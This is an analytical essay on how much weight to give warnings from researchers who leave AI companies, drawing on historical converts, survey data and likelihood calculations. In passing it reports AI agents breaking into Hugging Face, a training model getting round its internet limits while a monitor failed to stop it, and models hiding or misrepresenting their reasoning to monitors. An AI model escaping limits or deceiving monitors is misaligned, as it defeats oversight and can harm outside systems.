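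Finally, she thinks the prodigals narrow the range of remedies. A former executive tends to propose putting the engineers back in charge, or a little regulation, which reassures people that nothing fundamental needs to change. Six months later, in *Story ate the world. I'm biting back*, Maria (2020) added that films like *The Social Dilemma* crowd out people who suffered from the technology and those who "wrecked their careers" by speaking up early. She also noted that the modern version of the parable leaves out how the original son hits rock bottom and expects never to regain his former status.

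When Maria Farrell announced her essay *The Prodigal Tech Bro* (2020) on the blog Crooked Timber, readers raised good objections. One, writing as Aubergine, thought that these stories attract attention because they are about betrayal. It isn't news when a lifelong critic criticises a company. If the former executives fell silent, the media might simply lose interest, and the activists would be no better off. Another, Kiwanda, saw no evidence that the men Farrell named felt entitled to attention, and pointed out that they had little in common except that most had worked at Google. A third cited Milovan Djilas, the Yugoslav leader who turned against communism, as someone who understood it better than its right-wing opponents did. Neither the discussion nor Farrell's essay includes figures on whether attention to converts takes anything away from earlier critics.

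The quarrel resumed over AI. Google had pushed out Timnit Gebru in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, though Google said she had resigned. When Hinton left in 2023 to general admiration, Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had organised protests there, complained that he had not stood by Gebru and her colleagues when they were taking the risks. Hinton told CNN that their concerns were less existentially serious than his own. Whittaker's criticism is fair as a judgement of Hinton's character, but it has little bearing on whether machines may escape control, and Gebru had not made the same claim about that. Farrell's charge of timidity does not fit the AI insiders of 2026 well, since Kokotajlo's group wants international rules that would postpone superintelligence to 2040.

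### Warnings as advertising

A more common suspicion is that talk of extinction helps sell the product, because a machine that might end the world must be very powerful, and power attracts customers and investors. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and presents the promised benefits as dangers. On this view, even an honest critic helps promote the company.

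The charge is strongest against chief executives, who get richer as their companies become more valuable. It also applies to some former employees, which their admirers overlook. A person who leaves with valuable shares still profits if the public comes to think the technology is almost magical, so keeping the shares can be a reason for suspicion, just as giving them up is a reason for trust.

Kokotajlo conceded on 80,000 Hours that company leaders' statements might contain a lot of marketing hype, but said that many researchers at the companies believed them, as did many people outside, himself included. That is reasonable evidence that the statements are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are accurate, because researchers who work together and read the same forecasts may share an error. A better reply is that Hinton was voicing the same worry in 2015, years before the companies were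 selling chatbots.

Political spending is evidence against the simplest version of the charge that these warnings are advertising. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on American elections) that campaigns against candidates who want stricter regulation of AI. If the warnings were meant to promote AI, its backers would be unlikely to fund campaigns against the politicians who take them seriously. Yet a company could want both a public in awe of its product and a legislature that leaves it alone. What the speaker asks for is therefore a better guide. A vague statement that AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons does the industry no harm and may flatter it. A demand for a binding limit on training, or for inspectors who can stop a release, is less likely to be advertising because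 meeting it would greatly restrict the industry.

### Ex-Communists, apostates and the people who welcome them

Suspicion of converts has a long history outside technology. The Italian novelist Ignazio Silone once joked to the leader of his country's Communist party that "the final struggle will be between the communists and the ex-communists". Deutscher (1950), in *The Ex-Communist's Conscience*, thought the joke held "a bitter drop of truth", because former believers had become the most active fighters in the propaganda war against the Soviet Union.

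In "The Ex-Communists", published in Commonweal in March 1953, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt borrowed a distinction from Whittaker Chambers, a former Soviet spy whose memoir had made him a hero to American conservatives. The distinction was between *former* Communists, who had left the party and moved on, and *ex*-Communists, who had changed sides but kept communism at the centre of their lives. Arendt criticised ex-Communists for keeping their old way of thinking. They still divided the world into two camps, regarded anyone in the middle as a dupe, and thought that a great enough cause justified informing on people.

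Two months later the congressman Chet Holifield asked what rewards "these professional ex-Communist witnesses" received, and complained that they owed their prominence entirely to their past. It was a good question, but the case of Chambers suggests that the answer may do little to settle whether a witness is telling the truth. Chambers had accused Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, of spying, and most historians now think he was right. Arendt's husband, Heinrich Blücher, read the memoir before she did and wrote to her that the allegations were undoubtedly correct. Arendt objected to what Chambers had become, and to his belief that he had no choice but to inform. Chambers had resigned from a senior post at Time and exposed his own earlier false testimony, but his accusation was hard to dismiss because he had produced copied documents to support it.

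In *The Politics of Religious Apostasy* (1998), the sociologist David Bromley distinguished the roles that people take up when they leave a religious group. Most are defectors, who settle the terms of their exit and go quietly. An *apostate*, in his sense, changes loyalties completely in the middle of a bitter dispute and joins a coalition of the group's opponents. The coalition provides an audience, and it prefers a story in which an innocent person was captured, saw the truth and escaped. Testimony can shift towards what the coalition wants to hear without anyone lying. James Lewis found in the 1980s that people who had been forcibly "deprogrammed" judged their old religious movement more harshly than people who had left by themselves, although part of the difference may be that families intervened in the worse cases.

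Other scholars think that this research made it too easy to ignore apostates. They can point to Deborah Layton, who escaped from Jonestown, the Peoples Temple settlement in Guyana, in May 1978. The next month she swore an affidavit that its leader was rehearsing his followers for mass suicide. She had joined his opponents and had reason to be bitter. In November more than 900 people died there. Layton had described rehearsals she had seen, and an embassy official could have asked others about them. The social pressures that Bromley describes are a reason to look for confirmation of an apostate's claims rather than ignore them.

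AI researchers who leave a company for a safety non-profit also join colleagues who favor a particular story. Bromley's categories fit them only loosely, because many of them already held the same views and had the same friends while they worked at the company.

### Norma McCorvey's reversals

Norma McCorvey was "Jane Roe", the plaintiff in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 case in which the US Supreme Court recognised a right to abortion. In the 1980s she became a public supporter of that right. In 1995 she was baptised by an evangelical minister who led protests outside the clinic where she worked. She spent the next two decades campaigning against abortion, and her role in the case made her an especially valuable convert for its opponents.

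In the documentary *AKA Jane Roe* (2020), filmed in the months before she died in 2017, she agreed that her campaigning had been an act and said that anti-abortion groups had paid her and told her what to say. The film-makers traced at least $456,911 in gifts to her. Rob Schenck, a minister who had worked with her, confirmed the payments and regretted them. Others who had known her for years, including the priest Frank Pavone, insisted that her conversion was sincere and that she had never wavered in private.

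No version of her story can be taken on trust. In 1987 she admitted that her old claim to have become pregnant by rape was false. The payments gave her a reason to exaggerate her opposition to abortion, while the documentary gave her a last large audience and a chance to get back at people she felt had used her. The film-makers also paid her, though they said the fee was modest. Shortly after her baptism she told a television interviewer that she still thought abortion should be legal early in pregnancy, so she may have held a mixed view throughout that each side simplified.

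Over two decades, the payments to her came to a little over $20,000 a year, enough for a poor woman to live on but not a fortune. To weigh what she gained against what she gave up, listeners needed to know about the payments, but the public learned of them only after her death. Her gains and losses had no bearing on whether abortion is right or wrong, because she had no special knowledge of its morality. People who found the arguments on either side convincing in 1995 had no reason to change their minds in 2020.

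### How rewards attract imitators

When listeners reward converts, they give other people a reason to convert, or to pretend they have. Suppose 100 people leave AI companies in a year and 5 of them sincerely warn the public. Listeners can be confident that each speaker means it. Journalists, donors and conference organisers then treat the 5 so well that 5 other leavers, who aren't worried, begin to say the same things. Now only half of the 10 warnings are sincere. The original 5 are as honest as before, but a listener who can't tell the groups apart should believe each of them less.

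Imitators weaken the evidence by more than half. This assumes, as with the loyal employee earlier, that sincere warnings are ten times as likely when a company's safety practice is inadequate, at 5 per 100 leavers compared with 0.5 when practice is adequate. It also assumes that imitators warn equally often in both cases.

| Imitators per 100 leavers | Share of warnings that are sincere, if practice is inadequate | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Listener's probability of inadequate practice (0.30 before) |
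|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 83% | 4 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 20% | 1.2 | 0.34 |

If one in 100 people who leave a well-run company imitates a sincere warner, a warning loses more than half its force, because fewer than one in 100 would give a sincere warning.

This problem has occurred in other fields. Harvey Matusow, who had been a Communist and an informer for the FBI, became a paid professional witness in the early 1950s and toured the country for Senator Joseph McCarthy. In 1955 he published *False Witness*, in which he said he had lied about many of the people he named, and a judge ordered new trials for two convicted Communist leaders. Prosecutors then charged him with perjury over his recantation, and he went to prison. Some people who claim to have left a group never belonged to it, and Daniel Carson Johnson discusses them in a chapter of Bromley's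 book. Maria Monk's lurid 1836 book about a Montreal convent sold widely. She claimed to have escaped from the convent, but visitors who inspected the building found that it didn't match her description.

Nobody has shown that any departing AI researcher invented a fear. Exaggerating a fear would be much easier than faking a job at OpenAI, which former colleagues would quickly expose. The exaggeration need not be deliberate. A researcher who puts the risk at 5 per cent gets less attention than one who puts it at 50, so a researcher's estimate may drift upwards without any intent to mislead. Audiences can limit the damage by giving more weight to claims that somebody can check, such as the date on which a company skipped a test, because people without inside knowledge can't safely make them up.

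### Interests on the other side

Every gain described here is a reason to give the speaker's word less weight, but not evidence that the warning is false. Even a listener who thinks the speaker would have issued the warning whatever the facts should assign it a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the probability of inadequate practice at its starting value of 0.30. People who conclude that there is nothing to worry about because AI warnings are hype have lowered that probability without evidence. The speaker's motive matters even less when the speaker offers arguments or documents that a listener can examine.

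The same questions about loss and gain should apply to people who dismiss the warnings. Leading the Future has spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, and its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. When such backers call the dangers exaggerated, a listener learns little, since they would probably say so in any case. An author who has built a career on debunking AI also has an audience to keep. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a New York Times report that Brockman was withdrawing his support for Leading the Future by the end of September 2026, after intense criticism. A wish to end the criticism is enough to explain the withdrawal, so campaigners for regulation can't infer from it that he now thinks stricter rules would be wise.

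## What insiders know, and what the silence of others shows

A former insider can be sincere, unpaid and free of grudges but still know little about the danger they describe. Someone who works at an AI company learns a lot about some matters, only part of the picture on others, and almost nothing about what AI systems will do in ten years.

### Events, conduct and forecasts

Former insiders sometimes describe *events* they witnessed, such as a manager approving a model before the testers had finished. To believe such an account, a listener needs to trust little more than the speaker's honesty and ordinary memory. Access makes the most difference for these claims because an outsider could not have known about the events.

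An insider who makes a claim about a company's general *conduct*, such as that it habitually cuts tests short, has to generalise from the launches and colleagues they happened to see. Marta, the invented safety tester, may have watched four rushed launches and know nothing of twenty careful ones in another division. Her sample may also be skewed if colleagues bring her only the models that worry them.

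Inside access helps least with forecasts about future AI. It helps a little, because someone who used an unreleased model in March has a good idea of what the public will be able to do in September. But the arguments about whether people could control machines far more capable than themselves are mostly public, and researchers with the same access disagree about the answer.

A single resignation essay may contain all of these within a few paragraphs.

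### What David Robinson could see

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic in October 2026 and then gave interviews. His statements include claims of every kind, and he distinguishes between them more carefully than most.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed the most alarming events in Robinson's essay. OpenAI had announced its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported at the time in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Robinson also described a model in training that got round the limits on its internet access. A monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down as intended, according to a Chinese account of the essay, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed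 this breakout too, and paused training of its most advanced models in late September because of it, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains. Robinson also mentioned that Anthropic had accidentally disabled its own safeguards, which the company had already admitted.

His firsthand evidence was less dramatic. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never met a colleague with safety experience in aviation, nuclear power or the financial system. This is a good example of a claim that depends on inside access. It is specific, he was in a position to notice, and OpenAI could embarrass him by naming such a person. But it covers only the people he met, and in a company as large as OpenAI he may have missed some who had that experience.

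Robinson also said that his team was too busy building and testing systems to change anything fundamental, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian report that draws on Business Insider. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports that he said on Ezra Klein's podcast that OpenAI went on training and releasing the models it was warning the public about. Anyone can check most of that by comparing the dates of the warnings and the launches. Robinson wrote the warnings, so he is playing down his own work when he says they changed little.

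His central complaint is that OpenAI's general conduct isn't nearly careful enough. He was well placed to judge this, because writing the safety reports required him to find out what other teams did. He had less evidence about OpenAI's competitors. According to Financial Express, he called the incidents "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate." But he had spent those years inside one company, and for the others he had to rely on what they published and what friends told him. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his comparison with nuclear power, in which OpenAI "and other labs" work with far less redundancy (backup protections that still hold when one fails). His job qualified him to describe the AI companies' side of that comparison.

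Robinson made his forecasts more tentatively. On NPR he said that losing control of AI worried him most but was "still a little ways out", then corrected himself to say he thought it was. In the essay he quoted Paul Christiano's recent warning about losing control of AI and argued that if Christiano is right, the time for trial and error is over. That argument is sensible, but it depends on Christiano's forecast, so a listener who has already taken that forecast into account should not count Robinson's essay as a second one that agrees with it.

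In the NPR interview, which appears in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Robinson said directly what the essay had left readers to infer, that he went into AI expecting to build useful tools that helped people get work done, manage their calendars and be "more human". His colleagues were enthusiastic about AGI, but the idea that it might leave people with too little to do had seemed far-fetched to him. He also said that releasing models and fixing problems as they appeared, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, had worked well for chatbots.

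By his own account, fear of extinction was not why he joined OpenAI, and he once approved of the method he now rejects, so his change of mind about it is real evidence. But the reason he gave was that AI agents now act in the world and need much stricter safety than models did a few months earlier, and most of that is public. A listener who already knows about the agents and the break-ins has much of the information that changed his mind. For that listener, his warning mainly adds his judgement that the precautions inside were not "in the right ballpark".

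OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The September pause supports the claim about pausing, but it came after a safeguard had failed, which is the habit Robinson was criticising. Later in October the company resumed training without any internet access for its most capable models. By then it had set agents to look for weaknesses in the remaining connections, and they had found some in almost every one. Robinson's supporters can read this as proof that he was right about the precautions, and OpenAI's as proof that the company corrects itself. The reply, as quoted by Mint and WBOI, doesn't address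 his claim about the missing experts from aviation and nuclear power, which would have been the easiest to refute.

### Claims that nobody outside can check

An unusual amount of Robinson's work at OpenAI was public, so readers can compare his description of the company with the safety reports he wrote. Most former insiders worked on things the public never saw and, like Kokotajlo, are not allowed to reveal them after leaving.

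Confidentiality most weakens claims about events, which are otherwise the easiest to check. If a former employee says that a model deceived its testers in March, the company has the records, and she may not be free to share them. Listeners then can't distinguish someone who saw something terrible but may not describe it from someone who saw nothing in particular but hints otherwise. "I can't tell you what I know" should therefore persuade them little, though it tends to sound impressive.

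The company is freer to choose what it discloses. It can publish a reassuring test result and withhold a worrying one, so outsiders may hear a vague charge and a precise denial and conclude that the denial is better supported. Joshua Achiam, who left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July 2026, raised a related problem about the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed for mishandling information. According to 爱范儿, he didn't think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but he thought it mattered a great deal what kind of information they had mishandled, which OpenAI had not said. An outside examiner with a right to see the records could settle such questions without publishing the secrets.

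### Knowledge that goes out of date

A former insider's knowledge can also go out of date. An accurate account of a past event, such as a rushed test in March 2024, stays accurate, but a description of how a company behaves may be wrong within a year, after a new head of safety, a scandal or a merger of two teams. Robinson himself judged that the care models require had changed a great deal in a few months, and OpenAI revised its rules on internet access within weeks of his leaving.

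Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, more than two years before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Irving left in 2019. Both may be excellent forecasters of AI, but they have no firsthand experience of how OpenAI handles its present models. A headline that calls them "former OpenAI researchers" omits their departure dates. Interviewers could help by asking speakers when they last saw what they are describing.

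### Having held both views

People sometimes say that converts are the best judges of a dispute because they have held both positions. This resembles John Stuart Mill's test in *Utilitarianism* (1861) for which of two pleasures is better. Mill thought the better one was the one that all or almost all competent judges, meaning people who have experienced both, prefer. People who have known only the lower pleasure may disagree, but they "only know their own side of the question."

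The test makes sense for pleasures because people find out what a pleasure is like by enjoying it. But holding a belief doesn't teach a person whether it is true. Someone who used to think AI was safe learned from that experience only what it is like to feel confident about AI.

A convert may understand the reasons on both sides well. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that. His remedy was to hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them, which doesn't require conversion. A lifelong critic who has worked through the companies' best arguments meets this standard, but a convert who never thought much about the old opinion does not. A listener can test a convert's understanding by asking for a statement of the old view that its present supporters would accept.

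Mill also consulted everyone who had experienced both pleasures, not just one judge, and followed the majority where they disagreed. This procedure is awkward to apply to beliefs because every convert prefers the opinion they hold now, whether they went from hope to fear or from fear to hope. Anyone trying to learn from these converts would have to compare the sizes of the two groups and what changed their minds.

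Robinson's case shows how rarely anyone fully meets the qualification. He has changed his mind about iterative deployment, but he has worked under only one system. Engineers who had moved between a nuclear plant and OpenAI could compare their methods from experience, but he said he never met a colleague who had done so.

### One volunteer from a staff of 5,000

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and 1 in 500 would warn the public in a given year even if nothing were badly wrong, perhaps because they joined already worried, misread a test or dislike the chief executive. The public would then hear about 10 warnings a year, and the chance of hearing none would be about 1 in 22,000. If something were badly wrong and 1 in 50 employees would warn, the public would hear about 100.

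In either case at least one warning is almost certain, so a listener who learns only that somebody has resigned from the company and raised the alarm learns almost nothing about it. But the number of people who did so is extremely informative, because 10 is easy to tell from 100.

The earlier calculation used the same probabilities, 0.02 and 0.002, and found one loyal employee's warning ten times as likely at a company with inadequate safety practice. The result here differs because the listener hears of the warning in a different way. Suppose a listener picks Marta's name from the staff list in January and asks in December whether she has warned anyone. The answer is ten times as likely to be yes if practice is inadequate, so the ratio is 10. If the listener instead waits for a name to appear in the news, one will appear whether or not practice is adequate.

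Real cases fall in between, because a listener would be struck by a warning from some employees but not from others. The table shows how the evidence weakens as there are more people whose warning would have been equally striking. In each row, the listener learns only that at least one of them spoke out.

| People whose warning would have been equally striking | Chance that at least one warns if practice is adequate | Chance that at least one warns if practice is inadequate | Likelihood ratio | Listener's probability of inadequate practice (0.30 before) |
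|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 3.9% | 33% | 8.5 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 18% | 87% | 4.8 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 63% | almost 100% | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 | 0.30 |

Seniority matters here because few people hold senior posts, whether or not they are wiser than their colleagues. Only one person led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, and perhaps twenty people at the company held posts prominent enough that their resignations would have made as big a story. Robinson's resignation therefore belongs near the top of the table. A warning from a previously unknown engineer belongs near the bottom, unless the engineer describes something that others can check.

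A listener who counts ten warnings must also count the 4,990 people who said nothing. Each warning has a ratio of 10, so the ten alone would multiply to ten billion. Each silence is slightly more likely if practice is adequate (0.998) than if it isn't (0.98), a ratio of about 0.98. One such silence is negligible, but nearly five thousand together far outweigh the ten warnings. On these numbers, the combined evidence favours the company unless at least 40 people warn.

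The figure of 39 is unreliable because it depends entirely on guessed rates. If 1 per cent of staff would warn whatever happened, a sound company would produce about 50 warnings, and a listener who had assumed 0.2 per cent would wrongly see them as overwhelming proof of a scandal. Between early September and early October 2026, at least five researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published warnings on or soon after leaving. These companies employ thousands of people, so five is about what the hypothetical sound company might produce in half a year. But it is also more than they produced in most earlier months, and a change over time at the same companies is better evidence than a comparison with a hypothetical one.

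### Why the count is hard to read

The number of insiders who have warned about AI risks depends on which departures count as warnings. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* described a wave of staff sounding alarms in early 2026 and included Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, though it noted that he had not specified why he was leaving. Infobae reports that OpenAI lost at least 14 senior people in 2026, but their jobs included operations and product as well as safety and ethics, and leaving for a better job is not a warning.

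Many people who do have worries leave quietly. Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers who had left OpenAI by that August, including its co-founder John Schulman. They followed Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led the team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Leike publicly accused the company when he left, but most of the others said little at the time. Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety had gone, and thought they had given up one by one. Schulman, who moved to Anthropic, said he was leaving to concentrate on making AI systems safe, not because OpenAI had failed to support that work.

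Such departures can be informative even when the people leaving make no statement. If safety specialists leave a company much faster than its other engineers, the most likely explanations are that they dislike how the company treats their work or that a competitor treats it better, and both reflect on the company's conduct. Higher pay elsewhere is another possible explanation, so it would help to know the departure rate for other teams before choosing among them.

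Silence is weaker evidence of sound practice when people are penalized for speaking. If a restrictive exit agreement silences half of the people who would otherwise warn, the invented company will produce about 5 warnings if its practice is adequate and 50 if it isn't. The evidence will then point to inadequate practice above about 20 warnings, instead of 39. Thirty warnings would therefore be reassuring if staff could speak freely, but damning under such an agreement. Some of the increase in criticism of OpenAI since 2024 may likewise reflect its decision in May of that year to stop enforcing such agreements.

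The calculation also assumes that each employee decides independently. Goldman's point about disciples, that agreement adds little when one person would have echoed another anyway, applies to resignations too. Employees may also be reacting to the same event. Suppose that in one year out of ten even a sound company features in an alarming news story that makes its staff ten times as willing to speak. A sound company could then produce 100 warnings in a year with such a story, so that many warnings would be only ten times as likely at a bad company. The listener's probability can't rise above about 0.81 however many people come forward.

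The Hugging Face break-in was a shared cause of this kind, and several of those who resigned that autumn had watched former colleagues resign first. Robinson opened his essay by conceding that such resignations had become "something of a cliché". According to Playtech, some critics alleged that the public resignations were part of a coordinated campaign to bring about government intervention, which the people accused denied. Robinson had hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to manage the attention, but this is compatible with his statement that the decision to speak was entirely his own. It matters more to a listener whether he formed his opinion of OpenAI independently than whether he chose the date independently. He had spent three and a half years in his job, so it is fairly likely that he formed his opinion independently.

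The frequency of letters of this type might be a sign of how many insiders are worried, although a single letter was never strong evidence of that. Some readers online complained of fatigue, which is a natural reaction but nearly the opposite of the right one. 爱范儿 reports that one commenter on the forum Hacker News said such a letter now appeared every two weeks.

### Staff who stayed

Warnings from people who resign don't include the views of worried employees who stay. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. More than two dozen unnamed sources told her that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was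 fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about restricting the strongest models to internal use.

Two dozen people are few compared with the thousands who work at these companies, and both they and the reporter influenced who was included. By the arithmetic above, almost any large AI company would have that many worried employees. But the sources also described what their colleagues thought and what happened in tests, which makes the report more useful than two dozen opinions. Employees hear the arguments in meetings and can tell a journalist that a great many people hold a view. Their estimates may be too high, because worried people spend time with other worried people. Mills also described her sources only as familiar with the debates, and some were outside the companies.

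Her anonymous sources risked less than someone who resigns in public, so their candour is weaker evidence of conviction. Their anonymity also means that nobody can look up what they thought three years ago. But they gained no fame, book contract or following, and they were under no pressure to exaggerate to justify giving up a career.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, in the statements Mills reports, disputed that many staff hold these fears. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had already delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. A company that thought the report plainly false would probably have said so, though press offices often avoid arguing with their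 own employees in public.

Some of the fears she reports are also forecasts. One researcher told her that if models become smarter than people, they will be able to trick people successfully. The researcher may be right, but philosophers were making this argument before either company existed, and an unreleased model's behavior supports it only to the extent that the model has already tricked someone. Sources did say that the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. That is a claim about events, which the companies or an outside tester could confirm.

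### People who became less afraid

A researcher whose worries fade has no reason to resign over it. Suppose Marta joins an AI company expecting disaster, spends two years testing models, and concludes that the problems are more manageable than she thought. She stays, and perhaps mentions it to a friend. If she says so publicly, listeners may well assume that her salary changed her mind, and they can't rule that out. The public is therefore far more likely to hear about insiders who grow more worried than about those who grow less worried, even if both are equally common.

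Some prominent people do become less worried. Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the 2024 letter on the right to warn, said in January 2026 that he had become much more optimistic over the previous year because he thought he had found a way to build capable AI that has no goals of its own. Inside access and personal sacrifice don't add to his credibility here, since he isn't a company employee and his reason was a research idea that other scientists can examine. His example shows only that people's views on AI risk can shift in either direction.

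### What other AI researchers think

Surveys reach people who neither resign nor sign letters, so they give a rough idea of how common these fears are among researchers in general. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey, covers 4,260 people who had written papers on AI. Only 3 per cent named a risk to human existence as their greatest worry. Malicious use came first at 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Nine per cent thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the British public in a separate survey.

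Asking people for their greatest worry doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone who gives extinction a one in ten chance may still worry more about fake news. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked researchers for a probability, and roughly 40 per cent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such a question treats researchers as oracles and hides their uncertainty. They also fairly point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Their own reading is slanted too, since they present the 3 per cent as a corrective to the attention that long-term risks receive.

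A smaller survey suggests that both results can hold at once. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that 77 per cent of 111 AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated. The figures total more than 100 per cent, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since a danger can deserve work even if newspapers exaggerate it.

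On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, AI safety researchers in Field's survey averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The experts who knew least about ideas from AI safety were also the least worried, and Field infers that researchers need better explanations of the ideas. But the link could equally arise because people who are already worried read about those ideas. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

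Neither survey is a sample of the people who matter most here. About three-quarters of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worked at universities or research organisations, and both surveys had response rates of 10 per cent or less. The larger survey dates from June and July 2024, two years before AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems, and opinions may have changed a lot since.

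Even so, the surveys help estimate the rate assumed in the selection calculation. If 3 per cent of a company's 5,000 employees had regarded extinction as their greatest worry from the start, ten public warnings would require only one in fifteen of those 150 people to speak. The share is presumably higher at a company such as Anthropic, which was founded by people worried about safety. Warnings about extinction should therefore surprise a listener less than warnings about something that few employees believed when they were hired.

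University researchers can't see the unreleased models that alarmed the people who spoke to Mills, so their calm is little evidence about those models. An anonymous survey that asked everyone at a leading company the same questions every year would give listeners better evidence. It would count the worried employees who stay and those who have stopped worrying, and show whether those numbers were changing before anyone resigned.

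## The resignation of Jacob Coxon, examined step by step

Without a survey of that kind, the public has to judge the mood inside AI companies from the people who speak up, and in September 2026 that was mostly Jacob Coxon. Coxon is a British mathematician, then 27, who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text, images and code. His resignation drew far more attention than any before it. He has also answered enough questions about himself for us to examine his case using all the questions that people should ask about a former insider.

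### What he posted and how far it spread

On Tuesday 8 September Coxon wrote on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and accused both of racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he heard executives and senior researchers privately express fears that they toned down for the press. He conceded that his resignation would not by itself slow the race.

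Coxon's argument was narrower than many of the headlines. He thought the companies' safety work was not enough to withstand the pressure of competition, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and he argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to continue.

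Coxon's thread had 150 million views by 10 September, when Forlini (2026) wrote about it in Fortune, and more than 170 million by 24 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Jan Leike's posts on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's farewell letter drew about 1 million in two days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Coxon's thread therefore drew about 28 times as many views as Leike's posts, although Leike had held a much more senior position. X counts repeat views by the same person, so the number of people reached is smaller than any of these figures.

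The argument can't explain the difference, because more senior people had been making it since 2023. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was readier to hear it. Most Americans had turned against new data centres that spring, and by September politicians of both parties were responding. Lichtenberg also mentions an *availability cascade*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems increasingly plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start from something as trivial as which accounts share a post in the first few minutes, and it can spread a true warning as readily as a false one. The 170 million views are therefore not evidence that Coxon is more believable than Sharma. In a WIRED interview quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026), Coxon attributed his reach to timing, pointing to that summer's incidents of AI models escaping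 from test environments.

### Had he changed his mind?

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he worked on it, contrary to the view of many people that his resignation was a sudden awakening. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI, so he has reasons of his own to dislike the warning, but the history he gives is specific. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London residential college for people interested in technology and politics. In 2022 he reportedly received $20,159 from a scholarship programme for people concerned with the long-term future. The programme was run by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which funds a good deal of work on AI risk.

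The figure comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank that read the foundation's filings. Goertzel says that records naming recipients no longer seem to be public, so other people can't easily check it. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, rounds it to $20,000 and presents the award as a reason to question Coxon's motives. The award is a weak motive because a grant made four years earlier would not pay anyone to resign in 2026, though it does suggest what interested him at the time.

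Coxon's own account shows that he is not a convert to the belief that AI could be catastrophic. While still at school, he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to popularise the fear of runaway AI. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that it helped to shape his view of the world. Anyone impressed by an AI engineer who suddenly discovered the danger is therefore crediting him with a change he did not make and doesn't seem to have claimed. In the Wall Street Journal interview, which To Vima carried, he said that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Someone who had never worried about AI would have had little reason to choose an employer that way.

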